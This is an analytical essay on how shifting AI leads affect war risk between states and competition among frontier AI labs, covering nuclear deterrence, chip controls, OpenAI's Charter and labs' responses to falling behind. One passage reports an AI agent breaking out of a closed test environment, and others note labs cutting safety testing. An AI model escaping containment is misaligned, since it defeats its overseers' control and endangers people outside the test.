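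Fearon uses North Korea to show what nuclear weapons do for a weak state. It has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but the United States cannot safely invade it and, despite being far stronger, has had little ability to coerce it. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so a state that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger opponent. So AGI might make its owner enormously rich without letting it dictate terms to Russia or China.

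Nuclear weapons limit how bad a deal the weaker state can later be forced to accept, so it has less reason to attack now. They give less protection to less vital interests. Fearon allows that AI-enhanced weapons could help a state seize or hold marginal territory, and that better targeting might help China in the opening stages of an attack on Taiwan. He also expects states to respond to any threat to their nuclear forces with costly and possibly dangerous arms racing.

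Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue in AI Frontiers that sole possession of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. A state with vastly better AI could develop and field breakthroughs faster than its rivals could counter them, so their case doesn't depend on any particular weapon. Fearon would reply that new weapons still need factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. That seems right for the first few years, but it is less certain if AI and robots take over most of that work. His argument is strongest when the rival's lead is modest, as all leads are at present.

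Even if Fearon is correct, leaders may not believe him. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what decision-makers expect of AGI than on what it can do. Van Evera thinks Germany's window in 1914 was largely imaginary, but German leaders acted on it. Predd and colleagues found that stability also depended on beliefs in RAND's exercises. Clark concludes that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. But keeping them ignorant seems worse, because they could then find out suddenly in a crisis.

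The state that is pulling ahead could try to reassure the one falling behind. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They warn that a penalty for breaking the promise might look large today but be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. The leaders who made the promise may also change their minds or lose office. The United States could instead try to make such threats impossible, for example by building limits into the AI systems, but some of the more effective methods depend on technology that does not exist.

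Partial reassurance may still be enough, because a rival has several reasons to doubt that it will be destroyed. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 percent chance that AI can give a country decisive superiority, a 50 percent chance that the United States would be the country to get it, and a 50 percent chance that it would then use that superiority to destroy their state. The combined danger is 12.5 percent, well below every threshold in the table. If they were certain that AI can give decisive superiority and that the United States would get it, the danger would be 50 percent. To prevent an attack in the first row, the United States would then have to persuade them through its promises that the chance it would destroy their state was below one in three.

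### Which historical conditions carry over

The comparison between the historical cases and AI is weakest on speed. The declines in MacDonald and Parent's data were slow, whereas Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap between models fell by a third in one month. But that measure compares models' scores, not states' power, and the risk of war depends on how fast better models change military strength.

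Suppose AGI would eventually cut a state's chance of winning a war from 50 to 20 percent. With the war costs used earlier, a state with even odds attacks if it expects to lose more than 6.7 percentage points in a year. It would stay at peace if the shift took five years, at 6 points a year, but attack if it took four, at 7.5 points a year. Mueller assumes that armed forces and economies would need more than a few years to absorb AGI, which is uncomfortably close to the cutoff between four and five years. Nuclear weapons greatly raise the loss needed to trigger an attack because they make war so destructive. But this protection fails if leaders expect the rival's AI to remove their nuclear deterrent, which is the case that worries people most.

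In the same collection as Fearon's essay, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten the period in which states misjudge each other. Such a race would help with hidden information but worsen the commitment problem, which mattered more in Quek's experiment. Miles Brundage, another contributor, adds that racing makes companies and countries cut corners on safety.

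**Allies.** The historical pattern partly applies. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and a Dutch company makes the machines needed to print them, so the United States can gain a lot by working with allies. But no ally could take over the American position in AI as the United States took over Britain's in the Caribbean. Taiwan is also where an American war with China is most likely to start.

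Retrenching powers did best when they could give up one place without weakening the others. That looks harder in AI, because the same models and chips are used for business, spying and war. A state that stopped training leading models might fall behind in all three. But a follower that can catch up in 93 days loses much less by coming second. Jackson's account of separate races also suggests that a state could give up its lead in models and keep its lead in adoption.

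Fearon guesses that AGI would favour defenders on the battlefield, because attackers would still have to cross open ground under more accurate fire. If so, the old pattern should hold for territory. It is a poor guide to attacks on data centres, which a state can bomb without conquering territory, as the United States did with Iran's nuclear facilities. Technology is also easier to copy than land is to capture. This makes a lead harder to keep, but it means the state that is behind can try to catch up by copying instead of fighting.

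Leading powers had the least urgent reasons to retrench, and the same is probably true in AI. American leaders are likely to resist giving up first place for as long as they can. But rank in AI is much less clear than rank by GDP. In October 2026 a Chinese model outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on a well-known index, but not Claude Opus 5.5, so whether the United States was still ahead depended on which American company one looked at. With no obvious moment when the lead changes hands, leaders may find it easier to live with parity, or may argue about whether the change has happened.

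### What Washington and Beijing have done

So far, the United States has mostly tried to slow China down. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It partly relaxed these controls in December 2025, when President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and that the American government would take 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 was then one generation behind Nvidia's best.

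In September 2026 American security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. 佘 lists this among several American moves against the practice that autumn, along with reports by Anthropic and OpenAI. 佘 argues that distillation can help a company catch up but not lead, and notes that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences. Moonshot attributes the gains of its previous model, K3, to its own design. One model is weak evidence about a whole industry. If Chinese companies do depend on distillation, Washington can widen its lead by stopping it. Otherwise the gap will probably keep closing whatever Washington does, and accommodation will look more attractive.

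The same month, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes both governments as concerned about AI's risks.

| Conduct | Likely effect on China's AI | Best description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip export controls | Slows it | Attempt to slow a rival |
| Permission to sell the H200 | Speeds it up | Concession with a commercial motive |
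| Action against distillation | Slows it, if Chinese companies rely on it | Attempt to slow a rival |
| AI dialogue | Little or none | Limited accommodation |

The chip sales are the hardest to classify. They gave China something valuable, but accommodation means conceding in order to avoid conflict, and a government that takes a quarter of the proceeds evidently has other aims. The dialogue fits the definition better because it treats China as a partner in managing a shared danger, though it requires the United States to give up almost nothing and limits neither side's AI. None of this is retrenchment, since American companies and agencies are competing in more fields than before. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American policy in July as being at a crossroads, and by December the government still seemed to be pursuing both options.

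China's conduct fits Mueller's idea of a fast follower fairly well. Its companies have built efficient models with fewer chips and released many of those models for free, which makes an American lead less profitable without attacking it. The companies would probably have done much the same for business reasons, so this is not strong evidence about Beijing's strategy.

The American oil embargo of 1941 shows the danger of trying to slow a rival, because it gave Japan a reason to attack before its oil ran out. Chip controls are less dangerous, since the chips China already has keep working and its engineers have found ways to do more with them. But the controls would resemble the embargo if Chinese leaders decided that AGI was close, that its advantages would last, and that the controls would keep China from reaching it in time. American officials who describe the race as winner-takes-all while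 restricting China's access to chips make all three beliefs more plausible.

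## An AI company that is losing its lead

A government that falls behind in AI still has an army, while a frontier lab (a company that trains AI models among the best available) has only money, staff and lawyers. But a lab can do some things that a declining state cannot, such as sell itself to the rival that overtook it.

### How a company differs from a state

The commitment problem arises because a rising state cannot bind itself to share its later gains, but a rising company often can because courts enforce contracts. Two companies could write the permanent 70–30 split from the earlier worked example into a contract, or the declining one could buy shares in its rival. Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025, so it stood to recover a small part of whatever it lost to Anthropic.

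American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, which makes it harder for AI companies to promise each other that they will slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case that four consumers brought in September 2026 against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, and their evidence consists of public statements and press reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would not wait for one. The suit may well fail, but the plaintiffs want triple damages, and that risk discourages the kind of agreement that most resembles a treaty between states.

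A company can also merge, sell itself or close. Its owners then take their money and no longer need to care who leads, so losing is much less frightening for them than for a state's citizens. Managers may still resist a sale if they would lose their jobs, much as Powell's office-holders prefer a war that keeps them in power.

Staff can leave a company far more easily than citizens can leave a country. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened within days to move to Microsoft. The board also discussed a merger with Anthropic, but the companies did not merge, and Altman returned. Power can therefore shift between companies in a week, which makes the commitment problem worse. A lab that promised to stop training new models might also lose its researchers to a lab that had made no such promise.

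Companies cannot lawfully use force, so a fight between them does far less damage than a war. In the bargaining model, this makes fighting more likely. If the losses from fighting in the earlier worked example drop from 0.1 to 0.01 a year, a yearly decline of 3.4 percentage points is enough to trigger an attack, instead of 4.4. The model therefore implies that companies will fight more readily than states do.

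### When an incumbent fights and when it accommodates

*The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1984) gave the standard account of how an established firm should deal with a new rival. The firm first compares what it would earn by keeping the rival out with what it would earn by letting it in.

Suppose the price of a product is 100 minus the number of units on sale, and production costs nothing. A firm alone in the market sells 50 units at 50 each and earns 2,500. If it lets a rival in, the best it can do is commit to selling 50 units. The rival then sells 25, the price falls to 25, and the established firm earns 1,250.

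The established firm could instead commit to selling 80 units. A rival could then earn at most 100, by selling 10 units at 10 each, so it stays out if entry costs 100 or more. The established firm sells its 80 units at 20 each and earns 1,600, more than the 1,250 it would earn by accommodating the rival. But if entry costs only 25, the firm would have to sell 90 units to keep the rival out and would earn just 900. It does better to accommodate when entry costs less than about 54.

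The established firm in this example loses 1,250 if the rival enters, while the rival gains at most 625. Treistman quotes Tirole's argument that an incumbent has more reason to deter entry than an entrant has to enter, because competition destroys profits, to show how odd it is that great powers so often let new ones rise.

A lab that has already lost its lead is in a weaker position than this incumbent. Its rival has already bought chips and trained models, so the lab can only drive the rival out or live with it. *A Dynamic Model of Predation* (Shalem, Spiegel and Stahl, 2011) found that driving out a weak rival is an equilibrium strategy only if the dominant firm also commits to deterring everyone who might enter later. A later paper with the same title, by Rey, Spiegel and Stahl, returns to an incumbent that faces repeated entry. In AI, well-funded competitors keep appearing, and the overtaken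 lab is no longer dominant, so predation looks unpromising.

"Accommodation" has a narrower meaning here than in diplomacy. The firm accepts that its rival will stay in the market and invests in whatever way makes the rival compete less fiercely. Which investments work depends on how the rival responds to pressure.

| | Rival backs off under pressure | Rival pushes back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment makes the firm a tougher competitor | Invest heavily ("top dog") | Hold back ("puppy dog") |
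| Investment makes the firm a softer competitor | Hold back ("lean and hungry") | Invest heavily ("fat cat") |

*The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy*, an economist's teaching page, gives the example of a company that enters the audio market on a small scale so that Sony will not feel threatened.

AI labs mostly seem to answer a rival's release with one of their own. If so, a lab that has fallen behind should hold back at the frontier and specialise, to avoid provoking rivals. Yet labs announce enormous data centres years in advance, which looks more like a "top dog" strategy of investing heavily to make rivals back down. They may believe that rivals will eventually run out of money, or that leading is worth too much to settle for second place.

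Some studies of declining firms point to retreat, and others to greater risk-taking. In *Exit* (1985), Pankaj Ghemawat and Barry Nalebuff argued that in a shrinking market the larger of two equally efficient firms should leave first, because the smaller one can stay profitable for longer. Edward Bowman's *Risk Seeking by Troubled Firms* (1982) found that troubled companies tended to take bigger risks, which fits Levy's point about people facing a near-certain loss. Intel is a closer parallel to an AI lab, because it lost its lead while its market was growing. In 1974 it made most of the world's DRAM memory chips. A decade later it had a few percent of the market, and in 1985 it decided to quit and concentrate on microprocessors. It was an excellent decision, but Intel took about ten years to reach it.

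### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter promises to accommodate a rival by committing the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI made this commitment because it worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. The details would be agreed case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

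The Charter names no judge, so OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to building AGI. An optimistic board could easily conclude that OpenAI was still ahead. It is also possible that no single company would ever meet the trigger. If five labs each had an independent 30 percent chance of building AGI within two years, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 83 percent, but none would have a better-than-even chance.

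It is hard to tell whether the promise still stands. In 2025, Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional company, listed the promise as a safeguard whose fate was unknown. That October, Delaware's attorney general allowed the restructuring on several conditions, including that the new company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission (Delaware News, 2025).

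OpenAI's new principles, published in April 2026 as *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), leave out the promise. In them, OpenAI expects only that it will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That goes slightly too far, since OpenAI was still publishing the Charter, with the clause in it, in June. But the company has otherwise stopped mentioning the promise, and OpenAI (2026) names the five new principles as the guide for the policy agenda it released that month.

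A director who wanted to honour the clause would have some legal support. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security issues. The clause appears in the Charter under "Long-term safety", so a director could argue that this duty applies to the clause. Another director could reply that the Charter also requires OpenAI to be at the cutting edge, and that the mission is safest in OpenAI's hands.

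The people making that judgement would have other interests. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics of the company, finds that nine of the eleven directors of the controlling nonprofit also sit on the company's board. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* reports that the nonprofit holds 26 percent of the company and Microsoft 27 percent, and that the restructuring was mainly meant to attract more investment. OpenAI would be asking investors to accept the end of the race just when the winner's shares were worth most. The rival is not a party to the Charter and probably could not sue to enforce it. If the rival accepted OpenAI's help, the two competitors would be agreeing not to compete, which could bring another antitrust case.

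OpenAI once made another promise tied to AGI, in a commercial contract under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traced the wording of this clause over the years and found that it appeared to end on 27 April 2026, the day after the new principles came out. The two companies' 2025 agreement had required an independent panel to check any claim to have reached AGI, but the Charter's promise has never had an independent check.

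Anthropic is the obvious company for OpenAI to help. Former OpenAI employees founded it, and both companies often talk about the dangers of AGI. But Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, thinks that the split between them has intensified the race. Shared beliefs made Britain more willing to trust the United States around 1900. They do not seem to have had that effect on OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps because the two companies want the same customers and researchers.

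Altman's recent remarks do not suggest that he plans to step aside. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) reports that in October he described three possible futures to his staff. An international agency could police AI, the main labs could merge or pool their research, or one company could get so far ahead that it shut out the others. He preferred the first and called the third terrible, but reportedly said that OpenAI could not risk falling behind.

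### From stepping aside to stopping together

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for everyone to accept the same limits on how capable AI can become relative to people. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify a first limit, an inspector or a penalty.

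A shared limit addresses the main weakness of stepping aside alone, which is that less cautious labs carry on. It also suits a lab that is behind, because others can catch up while the leader waits at a threshold. The proposal can still be sincere. According to Constantin, OpenAI says that it suspended work on its strongest models in September, after an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If this is right, OpenAI has put safety ahead of its position at least once, though only temporarily and under the pressure of an accident.

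The labs have made more progress in talks than in binding agreements. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the three companies had been in contact for several weeks by mid-September. They have since planned a joint standards body, to start around the end of the year, with independent evaluators inside each lab. *Altman提出AI发展的三条"终局之路* (龙) reports that they still disagree about whether the body should run its own tests. OpenAI and Anthropic also negotiated a narrower deal to test each other's models, but it collapsed after reaching the contract stage (Ehsan, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, 2026).

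Governments may have to join any lasting arrangement. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that companies would have commercial reasons to join a cartel that included states, because members could charge governments more and keep access to valuable markets. State backing might also help with the antitrust problem if legislators or regulators granted a real exemption.

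### What companies did after falling behind

Seven cases from 2023 to 2026 give a rough idea of how AI companies respond to falling behind. The descriptions in the last column are judgements, and several of the cases could be described differently.

| Company | Main response | Best description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google, 2023 | Merged its two main AI laboratories and spent more | Reform at home |
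| Inflection, 2024 | Most of its staff moved to Microsoft | Left the frontier |
| Character.AI, 2024 | Founders returned to Google; it relied more on others' models | Left the frontier |
| Meta, 2025 | Hired rivals' researchers and spent more | Escalation |
| OpenAI, late 2025 | Delayed side projects to improve ChatGPT | Retrenchment at the edges |
| Apple, 2026 | Based its models on Google's | Burden shifting |
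| SpaceX, 2026 | Rented a data centre to Anthropic | Accommodation for money |

Google had the strongest AI research when OpenAI's ChatGPT surprised it in November 2022. The following April its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced he was combining Google Brain and DeepMind into one team to speed up progress. Google's parent company raised its capital spending from about $32 billion in 2023 to about $91 billion in 2025. Its Gemini 3 model, released in November 2025, was good enough that OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "code red" and put off advertising and shopping features so staff could work on ChatGPT.

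MacDonald and Parent found that only great powers that retrenched regained their rank. Google, however, recovered by reorganising and spending more, funded by its very profitable search business. After Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025, it paid about $14 billion for a large stake in the data company Scale AI, hired that company's chief executive and offered researchers at other labs enormous sums. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had championed open models in 2024, but in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. By late 2026, Meta's spending still had not put it in the lead.

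Apple took the cheaper course by basing the next generation of its models on Google's Gemini, which the two companies announced in a joint statement in January 2026. Apple said Google's technology was the most capable foundation available. It could do this because it makes its money from phones, so its commitments are largely independent of one another in MacDonald and Parent's sense. Apple had also never led in large language models, so it was mostly giving up an ambition to lead rather than an existing lead.

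In March 2024, less than two weeks after Inflection released a model that it described as close to OpenAI's best, Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff and paid the company about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its technology. Inflection's investors got their money back and its researchers got better-paid jobs with more chips, which is an easier way out than declining great powers have had.

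SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's company xAI, agreed in May 2026 to rent the capacity of its first large AI data centre to Anthropic. SpaceX continued to train its own models elsewhere. The rent was attractive, but the deal also strengthened a direct competitor, which a company competing for first place would hesitate to do.

Five of the seven companies gave up something, counting OpenAI's postponed projects and SpaceX's rented chips. Only Inflection and Character.AI clearly retrenched in the strict sense of reducing the overall cost of competing. The exact 95 percent confidence intervals for these two proportions are 29 to 96 percent and 4 to 71 percent, so the counts fit almost any view of how companies behave.

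### Lawsuits, hiring raids and hurried releases

Some of the same companies were also fighting each other. Musk sued OpenAI over its move away from nonprofit control. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* reports that he wanted Altman off the board and that a victory could have derailed OpenAI's plans to go public. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk had also led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets in 2025, which OpenAI's board rejected. His companies separately sued Apple and OpenAI.

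The trial took place in the same spring that SpaceX rented its data centre to Anthropic. Musk was helping one rival while trying to break up another, which looks a lot like Britain settling with France and Russia as its competition with Germany grew. Commercial need could explain the rental just as well.

Meta used both hiring and lobbying against OpenAI. In June 2025, Sam Altman claimed that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Six months earlier, Meta had asked California's attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. In bargaining terms, hiring a rival's researchers comes closest to a preventive attack, because it immediately transfers strength from the rival to the attacker. Such hiring is also legal, and the researchers usually welcome it.

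A government can harm a company more than its competitors can. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to give the American military unrestricted use of its AI, and the Trump administration labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its AI. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February. Opponents of retrenchment would predict that a rival would take Anthropic's place in this way, but Desmarais adds that some users boycotted ChatGPT and switched to Anthropic's Claude.

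The most worrying response to falling behind is to test less, because outsiders bear much of the risk. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, after previously allowing months. The same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring, weeks before its full safety report. These examples support Brundage's warning, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, about cutting corners. However, OpenAI and Google were both near the front at the time, so the pressure is not limited to companies that have fallen behind.

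A lab that is losing its lead can halve its testing to gain a few weeks, and it usually gets away with it. States have no close equivalent, because a declining power that attacks can lose the war and so has a reason to hesitate. Just as a count of wars omits sabotage, a count of lawsuits and hiring raids would omit cuts to testing, the conduct that matters most for safety.

### Why retrenchment may come later

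Seven companies over four years are a very small sample, and the best known either survived or sold at a good price. Small labs that stopped training large models attract little attention, so the table probably understates how often companies leave the frontier. Companies also describe their decisions flatteringly. Pichai presented the merger of Google's laboratories as a way to speed up, which was true, but he was unlikely to call it a response to losing even if it was one.

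Access to capital may matter more than any of this. Suppose that winning the race is worth $1 trillion and another year at the frontier costs $20 billion. Investors should fund that year if it raises a lab's chance of winning by more than two percentage points, so even a lab with poor prospects can keep going. If they came to value the prize at only $200 billion, the year would have to add more than ten points, and several labs would probably have to merge, specialise or close. AI companies have so far been able to raise money from investors who hope for a large return, whereas declining great powers usually had to live within their tax revenue.
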